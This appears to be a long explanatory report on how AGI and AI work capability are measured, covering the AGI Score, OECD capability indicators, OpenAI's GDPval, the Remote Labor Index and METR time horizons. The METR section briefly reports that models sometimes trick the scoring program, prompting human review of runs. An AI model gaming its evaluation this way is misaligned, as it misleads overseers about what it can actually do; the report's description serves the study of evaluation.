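Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, and Hiscott attribute the zeros to models being "frozen" after training, so they don't change in response to what users tell them. A model can still use whatever is in its context window, the text it can take in at one time. Hendrycks and colleagues call reliance on a very long context window a "capability contortion", because it uses working memory in place of storage. They think this fails for work that depends on weeks of accumulated experience.

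Some software saves notes about a user and gives them to the model at the start of the next session. Those notes could let the system name the botanist. Hendrycks and colleagues bar external tools from these tests, so their storage score measures only the model, not the whole system. Instead of saved notes, they would prefer a module that keeps adjusting the model itself.

In August 2026, the website for Hendrycks and colleagues' work still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nobody appears to have published an AGI Score for a 2026 system since then. At least one of these results, GPT-5's zero for adapting to changed rules, may not hold for current systems. Hendrycks and colleagues relate that task to ARC-AGI-3, on which GPT-6 Astra has since done well, though a score on one test can't be converted into points on the other.

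Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model with an AGI Score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on Khoja and Hiscott's article, he wrote that the latest models had made him more confident in this forecast, but he didn't give their scores. The other nine domains add up to only 90 points, so a model would need more than 5 of the 10 points for storage to score above 95%. Khoja and Hiscott think this will require a breakthrough comparable to the first reasoning models of 2024, while ordinary engineering should be enough for the other domains.

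### Can strengths make up for weaknesses?

Adding up ten domains lets a high score in one offset a low score in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that this overstates how general a system is, and proposes a stricter calculation based on the generalised mean:

$$M_p=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score in domain $i$, $n$ is the number of domains, and $p$ determines how much high scores can offset low ones. Setting $p=1$ gives the arithmetic mean, and $p=-1$ gives the harmonic mean. The result approaches the geometric mean as $p$ approaches 0, and the lowest score as $p$ approaches $-\infty$.

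Suppose a system scores 90 in nine domains and 10 in the tenth. The three means are:

$$\frac{9\times 90+10}{10}=82,\qquad 90^{0.9}\times 10^{0.1}\approx 72,\qquad \frac{10}{\frac{9}{90}+\frac{1}{10}}=50$$

Now suppose the developer can add 10 points to one domain, either the weak one or one of the strong ones:

| Calculation | Original score | Weak domain rises from 10 to 20 | A strong domain rises from 90 to 100 |
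|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 82 | 83 | 83 |
| Geometric mean | 72 | 77 | 73 |
| Harmonic mean | 50 | 67 | 50 |
| Lowest score | 10 | 20 | 10 |

The arithmetic mean treats generality as total breadth, so a 10-point gain counts the same in any domain. The geometric mean suits the view that abilities multiply one another's value. Good reasoning, for example, is less useful to a system that can't remember its conclusions. Doubling the score in any domain raises the geometric mean by the same proportion, so a gain of a few points raises it more in a weak domain than in a strong one.

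The harmonic mean treats weaknesses as bottlenecks. If the scores were speeds, it would suit a job with ten equal stages that each depend on a different ability. A stage done at one-ninth the speed of the others would take as long as the other nine together. Using only the lowest score means treating a system as no more general than its worst ability.

Fourati doesn't choose one of these, but averages the results for all values of $p$ from −1 to 1. GPT-4 gets 7 and GPT-5 gets 24. (Fourati used an earlier total for GPT-5 of 58, not 57.)

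Those figures depend on how the calculation handles GPT-5's zero for storage. A true zero would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other nine scores were, so Fourati replaces it with one millionth of full marks, which gives a geometric mean of 16. Using one thousandth instead would give about 31, and one hundredth about 39. Nobody has measured GPT-5's storage that precisely. The original zero also comes from pass marks, so it doesn't prove that the model has no storage ability at all.

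Fourati supports the stricter measure by noting that versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, and that these scores are closer to GPT-5's 24 than to 58. This is weak evidence because percentages on different tests aren't on the same scale. Easier puzzles would have raised the ARC-AGI-2 scores even if GPT-5 stayed the same.

The basic objection is sound, though, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of it in their own paper, though not in reply to Fourati. They write that a system with an AGI Score of 90% but no memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the ten domain scores along with the total. Khoja and Hiscott go further and call a system "arguably only as strong as its weakest link", which would lower GPT-5's score from 57% to 0%.

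### Do all ten domains matter equally, and do the abilities last?

A system with no long-term storage loses 10 points, the same as a system with no speed. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) argues that these failures aren't equivalent, because a slow system can still learn over time, but one that retains nothing can't build on experience.

Reynolds's argument relies on an idea from the philosophy of science, the homeostatic property cluster, which is a group of properties that tend to occur together because something keeps them together. Members of a species, for example, share many features because they have common ancestors and breed with one another. Reynolds thinks general intelligence is such a cluster, made up of abilities and the mechanisms that maintain them under stress. For instance, a person whose working memory is overloaded can fall back on long-term knowledge.

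Reynolds would therefore give more weight to the abilities most central to the cluster, judging partly by how strongly each correlates with *g* in people. An illustrative set of weights gives reasoning 14%, speed 6%, and storage only 7%, which is less than storage has now. These weights would raise GPT-5's score from 57 to about 64, even though its lack of storage is one of Reynolds's main complaints. An ability's correlation with *g* indicates how well it predicts people's other test scores, not how much a system would lose without it.

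Tests of on-the-spot reasoning strongly predict how people do on other tests, but this may not be true of AI, so Hendrycks and colleagues gave every domain an equal weight of 10% to reflect "agnosticism" about which matters most. They add that other weights could be reasonable. Reynolds answers that equal weights aren't neutral, because they imply that every domain is equally important. That's fair, but using weights from human data requires the larger assumption that human correlations apply to machines.

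Reynolds also objects that one test session can't show whether an ability is stable, and suggests three more measures. The first compares a system's profile before and after a change in conditions, such as a delay, reworded questions or the removal of its tools. The second tests whether the system makes fewer errors over repeated attempts. The third is how much of a lesson the system retains. If it answers 80% of questions correctly just after a lesson, then 60% after one day, 40% after three days and 20% after a week, it has retained 75%, 50% and 25% of what it learned, an average of 50%.

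Reynolds applied none of these measures to a real model, so the paper offers no evidence yet that they predict anything. It does propose a test of the account. If the account is right, two systems with similar totals but different stability should perform differently within six months of practical use.

The objection about single sessions is only partly justified, because the storage tests already take place in a new session after a delay. A frozen model also doesn't change between sessions, so waiting shouldn't lower its score on new problems. Repeating the tests without tools or with different wording would be more informative, because the AGI Score doesn't show how much these changes affect a system's results.

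### Does the human structure hold for machines?

There is some evidence that AI abilities rise and fall together, as human ones do. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac and by Richard Ren and colleagues, which found that many AI capabilities correlate strongly with the amount of computing used in initial training. These findings support something like a general factor but not the ten domains, because more computing could raise most scores together without grouping them as they are grouped in people.

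GPT-5's results suggest that AI abilities group mainly by format, such as text or images, rather than by the human domains. In working memory, it earned both points for text, neither of the 2 for sound and 1 of the 4 for images. Its points for speed all came from reading, writing and arithmetic. On Raven's puzzles, Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the puzzles as text instead of images. Factor analysis of many AI systems might therefore find a "text" ability and an "image" ability instead of working memory and speed. One model's profile can't establish that, however, and people's memories for words and images differ too.

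Dynamic mutualism holds that human abilities become correlated because they support one another as a person grows up. McGrew and colleagues studied these correlations in people aged 9 to 19. If the theory is right, an AI model's abilities needn't become correlated in the same way, because the model learns by a different process.

Some tests may also measure something different in a machine than in a person. A system passes the test of naming things quickly only if its Stroop effect is less than 90 milliseconds. The Stroop effect is the extra time people need to name the ink colour when the word "red" appears in blue, because they find it hard not to read the word. A model might show no such delay because it processes words and colours differently, so the result would be weak evidence of how fluently it retrieves names.

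Like DeepMind's ten faculties, CHC can still serve as a checklist. Its structure matters more when a few tests represent a whole domain. A person who sorts cards well after the rule changes will probably do fairly well on other reasoning tests, because those scores correlate in people. To show that they also correlate in AI systems, researchers would have to give the full set of tests to many models, preferably ones that don't share training data. Even then, if every model scored zero for storage, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did, researchers couldn't tell how storage relates to other abilities.

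## How do the OECD and OpenAI compare AI with human work?

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, rates AI on nine broad abilities and compares those ratings with the abilities each occupation requires. OpenAI defines AGI by the work it could do, and asks professionals to judge AI's output on sample tasks from their own jobs. The OECD's method can cover nearly every occupation but relies heavily on expert judgement. OpenAI's method evaluates finished work, but the result depends strongly on which tasks the test includes and what counts as success.

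### Nine scales with five levels

Economists often study automation by dividing jobs into tasks. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* gives two reasons for starting from abilities instead. A modern economy has thousands or even tens of thousands of distinct tasks, too many for policymakers to follow, and a single task usually draws on several abilities that AI may acquire at different times.

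In June 2025 the OECD published a beta version of its nine AI Capability Indicators. Each is a scale from level 1 (problems AI has already solved) to level 5 (every aspect of the corresponding human ability). The indicators include physical abilities, unlike the Center for AI Safety's ten domains.

| Domain | Rating, November 2024 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Benchmarks for about half of some 40 types of language task |
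| Social interaction | 2 | Analysis of well-known systems, including ChatGPT and a robot dog |
| Problem solving | 2 | Benchmarks and example systems |
| Creativity | 3 | Example systems, since no comprehensive benchmark exists |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2–3 | Three benchmarks, with a rating of what each question demands |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Analysis of how systems are designed |
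| Vision | 3 | 120 applications, and judgements about 32 component abilities |
| Manipulation | 2 | 11 benchmark tasks, all at the lower levels |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Published research, workshops and interviews |

The scale for knowledge, learning and memory shows what the levels mean in practice:

| Level | What the system does | Example tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stores structured facts and retrieves them exactly | Accounting, managing schedules |
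| 2 | Searches loosely organised information | Planning travel, gathering news |
| 3 | Extracts meaning from huge datasets and applies it to new situations, but can't learn in real time | Writing stories, summarising, programming |
| 4 | Learns step by step from the world and from other agents, and notices gaps in its knowledge | Household chores, supporting elderly people |
| 5 | Combines many kinds of knowledge, learning and memory as flexibly as a person | Scientific research, arguing legal cases |

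A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists developed the scales, and another 25 researchers reviewed them. For each domain, the experts looked for the highest level at which AI performs robustly and reliably. They used benchmark results where they could, and otherwise relied on competitions, studies of individual systems and their own judgement. Their judgement matters most at the top of the scales, where there are few tests.

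The vision rating had some of the broadest evidence. The experts sampled 120 applications of computer vision and put half of them at level 2, many at levels 1 and 3, only three at level 4 and none at level 5. They also rated 32 component abilities, such as detecting objects and analysing motion, using published research, a survey of computer scientists and answers from ChatGPT. Both exercises suggested that level 3 was the highest level at which computer vision performed robustly, although ChatGPT's answers are weak evidence.

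A rating describes the best that any kind of AI can do, rather than the abilities of a single system. In problem solving, the level 2 rating came from older symbolic software that plans logistics or checks designs within strict rules. Language models could take in problems described in ordinary words, a level 3 skill, but they were unreliable and could handle only problems at about level 1.

Nine specialised systems could each reach level 5 in a different domain without any of them being general, which weakens the OECD's suggestion that level 5 on every scale could mark human-level general intelligence. An evaluator could fix this by requiring one system to reach level 5 on every scale. The OECD also criticises Google DeepMind's definition of superhuman AGI as hard to measure, but its own level 5 will also be hard to measure until adequate tests exist.

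The order of the levels is also open to question, because AI may do some of the work listed at a high level before it has the abilities listed at lower levels. Scientific research is an example of level 5 knowledge, above learning from experience at level 4. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model has helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. A model might do this without learning continuously, by combining what it learned in training with a great deal of reasoning.

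The ratings are now mainly of historical interest. The OECD finalised them in November 2024, and its June 2025 article *From PISA to AI* left reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 to the next edition, planned for early 2026. In June 2026, the page for the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* project presented a new measure of occupations but no new ratings, and none appear to have followed by early December. The OECD also drafted a tenth indicator, for consciousness, which is in its technical report but not in the beta release.

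### From abilities to occupations

To connect the scales to jobs, someone has to decide what level each job requires. The OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* proposed doing this with O*NET, a US database that describes about 900 occupations. Job experts would rate a sample of occupations and tasks, and AI-based and statistical techniques would extend their ratings to the rest.

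The OECD used teaching as an example. One of a teacher's tasks is to adapt lessons to students' needs and interests, which the OECD tentatively judged to require level 5 in language, level 5 in social interaction and level 4 in problem solving. AI's 2024 ratings were level 3 in language and level 2 in the other two, which is two or three levels below each requirement.

In *The OECD AI exposure measure*, the OECD (2026) applied this idea to occupations as a whole. Its AI Capability Gap index measures the distance between what an occupation requires and what AI can do across the nine domains. A smaller gap means higher exposure, the potential for AI to affect the work. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* lists these results:

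| Occupational group | Overall gap |
|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 0.8 |
| Production | 2.0 |
| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 |
| Sales | 2.6 |
| Legal | 5.8 |
| Educational instruction | 5.8 |
| Community and social service | 6.4 |

The gap is at or near zero for billing clerks, bookkeepers and data entry keyers, and among the largest for psychiatrists, judges and firefighters. If AI's cognitive abilities rose by one level, high exposure would spread to computing, business and finance, and to parts of management and the life sciences. AI may already have improved that much. The only ratings the OECD has published predate most reasoning models, so the index probably understates how close AI is to being able to do these jobs.

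An overall gap can also obscure which abilities AI lacks. Suppose one occupation requires social interaction three levels above AI's, and another requires language, vision and manipulation each one level above AI's. Adding the levels gives both a gap of 3. If AI improved by one level in every domain, the second gap would close, but the first would still be 2. The OECD recognises that exposure has several dimensions, and separates occupations exposed mainly to language and reasoning systems from those exposed to robots and machine vision.

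*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) asks workers only about their work and infers AI's abilities from test results, because expert ratings of AI go out of date quickly while the demands of a job change slowly. It rates each test question from 0 to 5 on how much memory, reasoning and other abilities it demands, then finds the level at which a system starts to fail. The paper compares this to knowing how high an athlete can jump, which predicts the next attempt better than knowing that the athlete cleared 85% of previous bars.

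Prunty and colleagues profiled six AI systems on 18 abilities and surveyed 410 employees in six fields. The employees rated how important each ability was, not the minimum level needed, so a system could seem suitable for a task overall while lacking an ability the task requires. The OECD's required levels are better for finding such a barrier, while the tests Prunty and colleagues used are better for keeping the profiles of AI systems up to date. Combining the two would be more useful than using either alone.

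### OpenAI's definition and its five levels

OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition doesn't specify whether "most" refers to the number of tasks, the hours people spend on them or the wages they earn. It also doesn't exclude physical work, so a system that can only do computer-based work might not qualify, however well it writes and calculates.

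Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 the start of an "AGI era". However, EconoTimes (2026) concluded in October that the model's published test scores did not show whether it meets the charter's standard.

OpenAI has also used a scale of its own. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that the company had shown employees five levels of progress:

1. **Chatbots** can hold a conversation.
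2. **Reasoners** can solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools.
3. **Agents** can act on a user's behalf for several days.
4. **Innovators** can help to invent new things.
5. **Organisations** can do the work of an entire organisation.

OpenAI told staff that it was at the first level and close to the second. These levels describe kinds of activity, and the company published no test or pass mark for them. Progress also needn't follow their order, since a system might help make a discovery before anyone could trust it to work alone for several days.

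### How GDPval tests work

GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, comes closer to measuring the charter's idea. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they picked the mostly digital occupations that earn the most in total wages. This produced 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, software developers and property managers.

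Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task is a request, often with reference files, for a finished product such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a slide presentation. On average, each task would take an expert about seven hours.

For the main results, the researchers used a subset of 220 tasks, five for each occupation. Another professional from the same field received the request, the AI's work, and a human expert's work. Without knowing which was which, they chose the better one or called a tie. Pairs of judges reached the same verdict only about 71% of the time.

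The headline figure is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties. Suppose an AI and a human expert are equally good, and judges call a tie in 20% of cases. Each would win 40%, so the AI would score 60%. A score above 50% doesn't prove that the AI is better, so readers need to see wins and ties separately.

In the first GDPval results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied just under half of its comparisons with human work, and OpenAI's GPT-5 won or tied about 39%. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. OpenAI gave no GDPval score when it announced GPT-6 Astra, but it reported 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes per task.

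Even a perfect GDPval score wouldn't show that a model meets the charter's definition of AGI. The test leaves out manual work, and for each task a person has already decided what needs doing, gathered the files and written the request, so it measures the quality of the finished work much more than the model's autonomy.

### Complete freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, a joint project of the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests whether AI can complete the kinds of projects that clients buy from freelancers. For *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues collected 240 such projects, each with the client's brief, any input files and a professional's finished work. They include product animations, architectural plans, video games and data dashboards. The average project took the professional about 29 hours and cost about $630, though half took less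 than 11.5 hours.

Evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The share of projects that pass is called the automation rate. In the first results, from October 2025, Manus was the best agent, with a rate of 2.5%, and GPT-5 had 1.7%. Common failures included corrupted files, missing parts and amateurish work. The few successes were mostly in audio editing, image creation, writing and simple data displays. These scores are more than a year old, so they don't show how well the systems of late 2026 perform.

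The Index's evaluators agreed with one another about 94% of the time, far more often than GDPval's judges. This doesn't mean they were better judges, because nearly every project they evaluated failed badly, and it is much easier to agree on a bad failure than to choose between two competent legal briefs.

### Why one model can score 39% and 2%

GPT-5 matched or beat professionals in about 39% of GDPval comparisons but completed fewer than 2% of the freelance projects. Both results can be correct because the tests differ in their tasks, the context provided, the length of the work and the standard for success.

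Many GDPval tasks call for a document or spreadsheet, which suits a language model. Many tasks in the Index instead call for a video, a 3D model or a working game, so the system must use specialised software and check how the result looks or sounds. A model could therefore get much better at writing reports and gain almost nothing on the Index.

Other tests of professional work show how much scores depend on the choice of tasks. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) built *GDPx* around 11 fields where they expect advanced AI to be most valuable, such as chip design, cybersecurity and trading, and reported a top score of 12%. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists a top score of 75.5% on APEX-Agents, which covers investment banking, corporate law and management consulting. Mercor has a commercial interest because it recruits experts to help develop AI, but the gap between the two scores doesn't necessarily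 mean that either test is wrong.

*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) argues that choosing fields by their share of GDP, as GDPval does, is a mistake because AI affects the economy so unevenly. This is a good argument for tracking the most advanced models, but a poor one for testing OpenAI's definition of AGI, which refers to *most* valuable work and so requires a broad sample.

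Context also helps explain the difference. GDPval's requests usually specify what the product should contain and come with the relevant files. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 shorter requests with less guidance, it did worse. A freelance brief may leave more for the worker to decide, and the AI can't ask the client what they meant.

Longer tasks give a system more chances to fail. Suppose a system has a 95% chance of getting through each hour's worth of human work without a fatal mistake, and each hour is independent. It would complete a seven-hour task about 70% of the time and a 29-hour project about 23% of the time. Real mistakes aren't independent, and some can be repaired, but success still becomes less likely as tasks get longer. METR focuses on this effect by measuring time horizons, the length of task that a system can complete.

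GDPval and the Index also set different standards for success, and which is stricter depends on how good the human product is. If both products have faults, the AI can win a GDPval comparison with work that no client would accept. But a perfectly usable AI report that would pass under the Index loses in GDPval if the expert's report is slightly better.

To find out how much each difference matters, researchers would have to vary them one at a time. For example, they could ask GDPval's judges whether they would accept each product, as well as which one they prefer. Until someone does this, it would be wrong to attribute the whole gap between 39% and 2% to length or any other single cause.

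### What the scores leave out about jobs

Neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index measures job loss, since neither tracks whether employers buy AI, lay people off, or have the same staff do more. Both also test isolated pieces of work, but employees have to decide which tasks matter, deal with colleagues and take responsibility for mistakes.

The OECD designed its gap index to measure potential exposure, although Wealth Professional presents it as showing which workers face the most immediate risk of displacement. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* lists costs, regulation and social choices among the factors that will determine the actual effects. OpenAI's *Mapping Europe’s AI Workforce Opportunity* points out that licensing systems and local institutions slow changes to jobs even when AI's capabilities spread quickly.

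For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed a representative sample of US workers and found that exposure scores explain some of the variation in AI use between occupations and tasks, "but far from all". Use also differs a good deal among people with nearly identical jobs. In most occupations where people use generative AI, fewer than half of the workers do.

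The OECD's 2026 surveys of employers and workers in 14 countries provide more direct evidence. *The employment impact of AI* found no widespread job displacement caused by AI, and few firms said it had played a major part in staff cuts. The risk appeared larger for people early in their careers, low-skilled workers and those at large employers. Surveys of firms could miss some effects, such as a manager's decision not to advertise a vacancy.

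Exposure to AI doesn't measure how easily workers could find other jobs if AI displaced them. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) studied the 37.1 million US workers in the most exposed quarter of the workforce. About 26.5 million of them worked in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt to job loss. Another 6.1 million were in highly exposed occupations with little such capacity, mostly clerical and administrative ones. This kind of work also has the smallest gap on the OECD's index.

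## What does the length of a task say about an AI's ability?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a system can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need for them. This "time horizon" is good evidence of how fast AI is improving at self-contained software work with checkable answers. It is a much less precise measure of any single model's ability, and the few published figures for everyday work inside AI companies are far lower.

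### From timed tasks to a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One three-second task is to pick the shell script out of four files. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster.

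METR starts by timing professionals as they do the tasks. They have about five years' relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR excludes failed attempts and, if several people complete a task, takes the geometric mean of their times, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. For 21 of the original tasks, METR had no human times and relied on researchers' estimates.

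Each AI model then attempts every task about eight times, using software that gives it tools, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. A model sometimes finds a way to trick the scoring program, so human reviewers check suspicious runs. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which predicts the chance of success from the length of the task:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)\right)}$$

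Here $p$ is the model's chance of success, $t$ is the time the task takes a person, and $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon. The slope $\beta$ determines how quickly $p$ falls as tasks get longer. The logarithms are base 2, so an increase of 1 in $\log_2 t$ means the task takes twice as long. METR fits $h$ and $\beta$ to each model's successes and failures. When $t$ equals $h$, the two logarithms cancel and $p$ is 50%.

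Item response theory would infer a task's difficulty from the test results, but METR takes it directly from the human time.

Suppose a model has a horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 0.6. The curve gives these chances of success:

| Human time | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours | 32 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 86% | 77% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 23% |

The 80% horizon, $t_{80}$, comes from setting $p$ to 0.8 and solving for the length of the task:

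$$\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t_{80})=\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2}\approx 1.386,\qquad\text{so}\qquad t_{80}=h\times 2^{-1.386/\beta}$$

With a slope of 0.6, this model's 80% horizon is about one-fifth of its 50% horizon, or 1.6 hours. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were one-sixth to one-quarter as long as their 50% horizons.

The same curve would put the 99% horizon at a little over two minutes, but METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it has too few tasks to measure them. In a January 2026 METR note, one of the paper's main authors estimated that measuring one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty. If errors made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect model would succeed on only 98% of them, so it would have no 99% horizon.

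### From one hour to 27

In March 2025 the best model had a horizon of about an hour, up from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019. Kwa and colleagues plotted the leading models' horizons on a logarithmic scale against their release dates, fitted a straight line, and found that the horizon had doubled about every 207 days, or seven months. They trusted this trend more than any one model's horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts every model's result in the same direction.

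METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks in January 2026 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2019 barely changed, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR's new estimates included these:

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
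| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |

The intervals for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 overlap so much that the table can't establish which model is better. According to the January note, it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

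Models soon approached the limit of what these tasks could measure. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and in May 2026 METR added a warning to its public chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Earlier that year, a METR researcher had guessed in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, and doubted that colleagues could create new tasks quickly enough to measure them.

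On 20 November, METR published results on longer and harder tasks, along with a statistical index of capability. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. A horizon of 27 hours is well short of 100 hours, but the researcher's guess was about tasks like the old ones, so the new result doesn't settle whether it was right.

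A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, much shorter than the original seven months. It falls between the two recent estimates in Time Horizon 1.1, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The update therefore supports the view that progress is faster than the long-run trend, but it isn't evidence of a further acceleration in 2026.

Kwa and colleagues had projected that AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. A horizon that starts at 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months would reach that length around September 2027. This estimate assumes that the rate holds and that month-long projects are just longer versions of METR's tasks. The January note casts doubt on the second assumption, because METR's tasks are self-contained and most projects that take people months require working with others.

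### Work that a computer can't check

In the November update, METR also tested models on work that requires judgement. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But on coding and optimisation tasks, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people they tested. Models were also improving on the hard-to-score tasks, so the gap may not last.

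Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a computer can check the answer. The January note points out that developers could also train on any task METR can score automatically. To avoid overestimating how well models do real work, METR would have to make its tasks more realistic than the developers' own training exercises, which is hard. A long horizon on checkable tasks may therefore partly reflect what developers find easiest to teach.

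Judgement matters especially for forecasts about AI research. A researcher has to choose which question to study before writing any code, and may not find out for months whether it was a good choice. A model with a 27-hour horizon could save researchers much of their coding time even if people still had to choose the question.

### What a time horizon doesn't mean

The horizon has become influential because it is simple. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called the horizon "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". But people often misread it, and METR has tried to correct several mistakes.

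A 27-hour horizon refers to how long the task would take a person, not how long the AI works. Models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A long task also has to be a connected piece of work, such as debugging a system where each repair reveals another fault. A set of 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems therefore counts as 1,000 one-hour tasks rather than one long task.

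A model succeeds about half the time on tasks as long as its horizon, but its chance of success varies from task to task. When METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks close to its horizon, which was then about two and a quarter hours, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For a user, knowing which kind of task they have may be more useful than knowing its length.

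An employer also can't safely delegate every task shorter than the horizon. Some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds more than 98% of the time, especially when mistakes are hard to spot. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the work AI can take over. The AI may need help half as often, but its remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take a person longer to fix.

The January note says there is a good argument that AGI would have an infinite horizon, because it could complete tasks of any length that people can. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so growth would have to speed up at some point, and forecasts depend heavily on how it does. In the AI Futures Project's model, changing one assumption about this speed-up can put the arrival of an AI that automates coding anywhere from 2028 to 2050.

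However, people don't always succeed at long tasks either. In the original study, 286 of the 558 human attempts at tasks outside the shortest set succeeded. METR thinks many of the failures were unrelated to the tasks' difficulty, but a group of people taking METR's tests still might not have an infinite horizon.

### Are the tasks like ordinary work?

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and require no knowledge of a particular company, while an employee's work usually depends on earlier conversations and familiar code. Kwa and colleagues compared outside contractors with the people who maintained METR's own software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix the same problems, and AI performance was consistent with the contractors' times. A problem that takes a contractor two hours might therefore take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes. METR acknowledges this gap and recommends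 thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelancer could finish in two hours.

Kwa and colleagues also rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at similar rates on the messier half of the tasks and the less messy half. But METR could score all of these tasks automatically, so the result doesn't show that progress is equally fast on work that needs human judges.

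Horizons also differ greatly by subject. In a follow-up study, METR found similar horizons in mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. The UK AI Security Institute publishes time horizons for cyber tasks. Length also isn't always a good guide to difficulty. The price of a programming job should roughly reflect an engineer's hours, but OpenAI found that price didn't predict whether a model would succeed on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs. The January note could not explain this result.

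METR's main reply is that AI improves exponentially in other subjects too, even if the horizons start lower. This is a good defence of the trend, but anyone who wants to know what AI can do in a given job still needs tests from that job.

### How much depends on a few tasks?

*How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that only 14 tasks were between one and four hours long, the range that mattered most in 2025. Their topics were public, so a developer could raise its model's score by training on similar problems, perhaps unintentionally. A commenter agrees that individual measurements are noisy and easy to game, but points out that the exponential trend also rests on six years of earlier results and on other datasets.

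METR later tested how much its public tasks affected its estimates in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5–10% without those tasks, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from about 12 hours to about 7. Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on them. METR suspects the model is simply good at this type of problem, which would still mean that a few tasks had a very large effect on its result.

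Even failures on easy tasks can distort a model's horizon. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled. The 50% horizon fell despite the better results because failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

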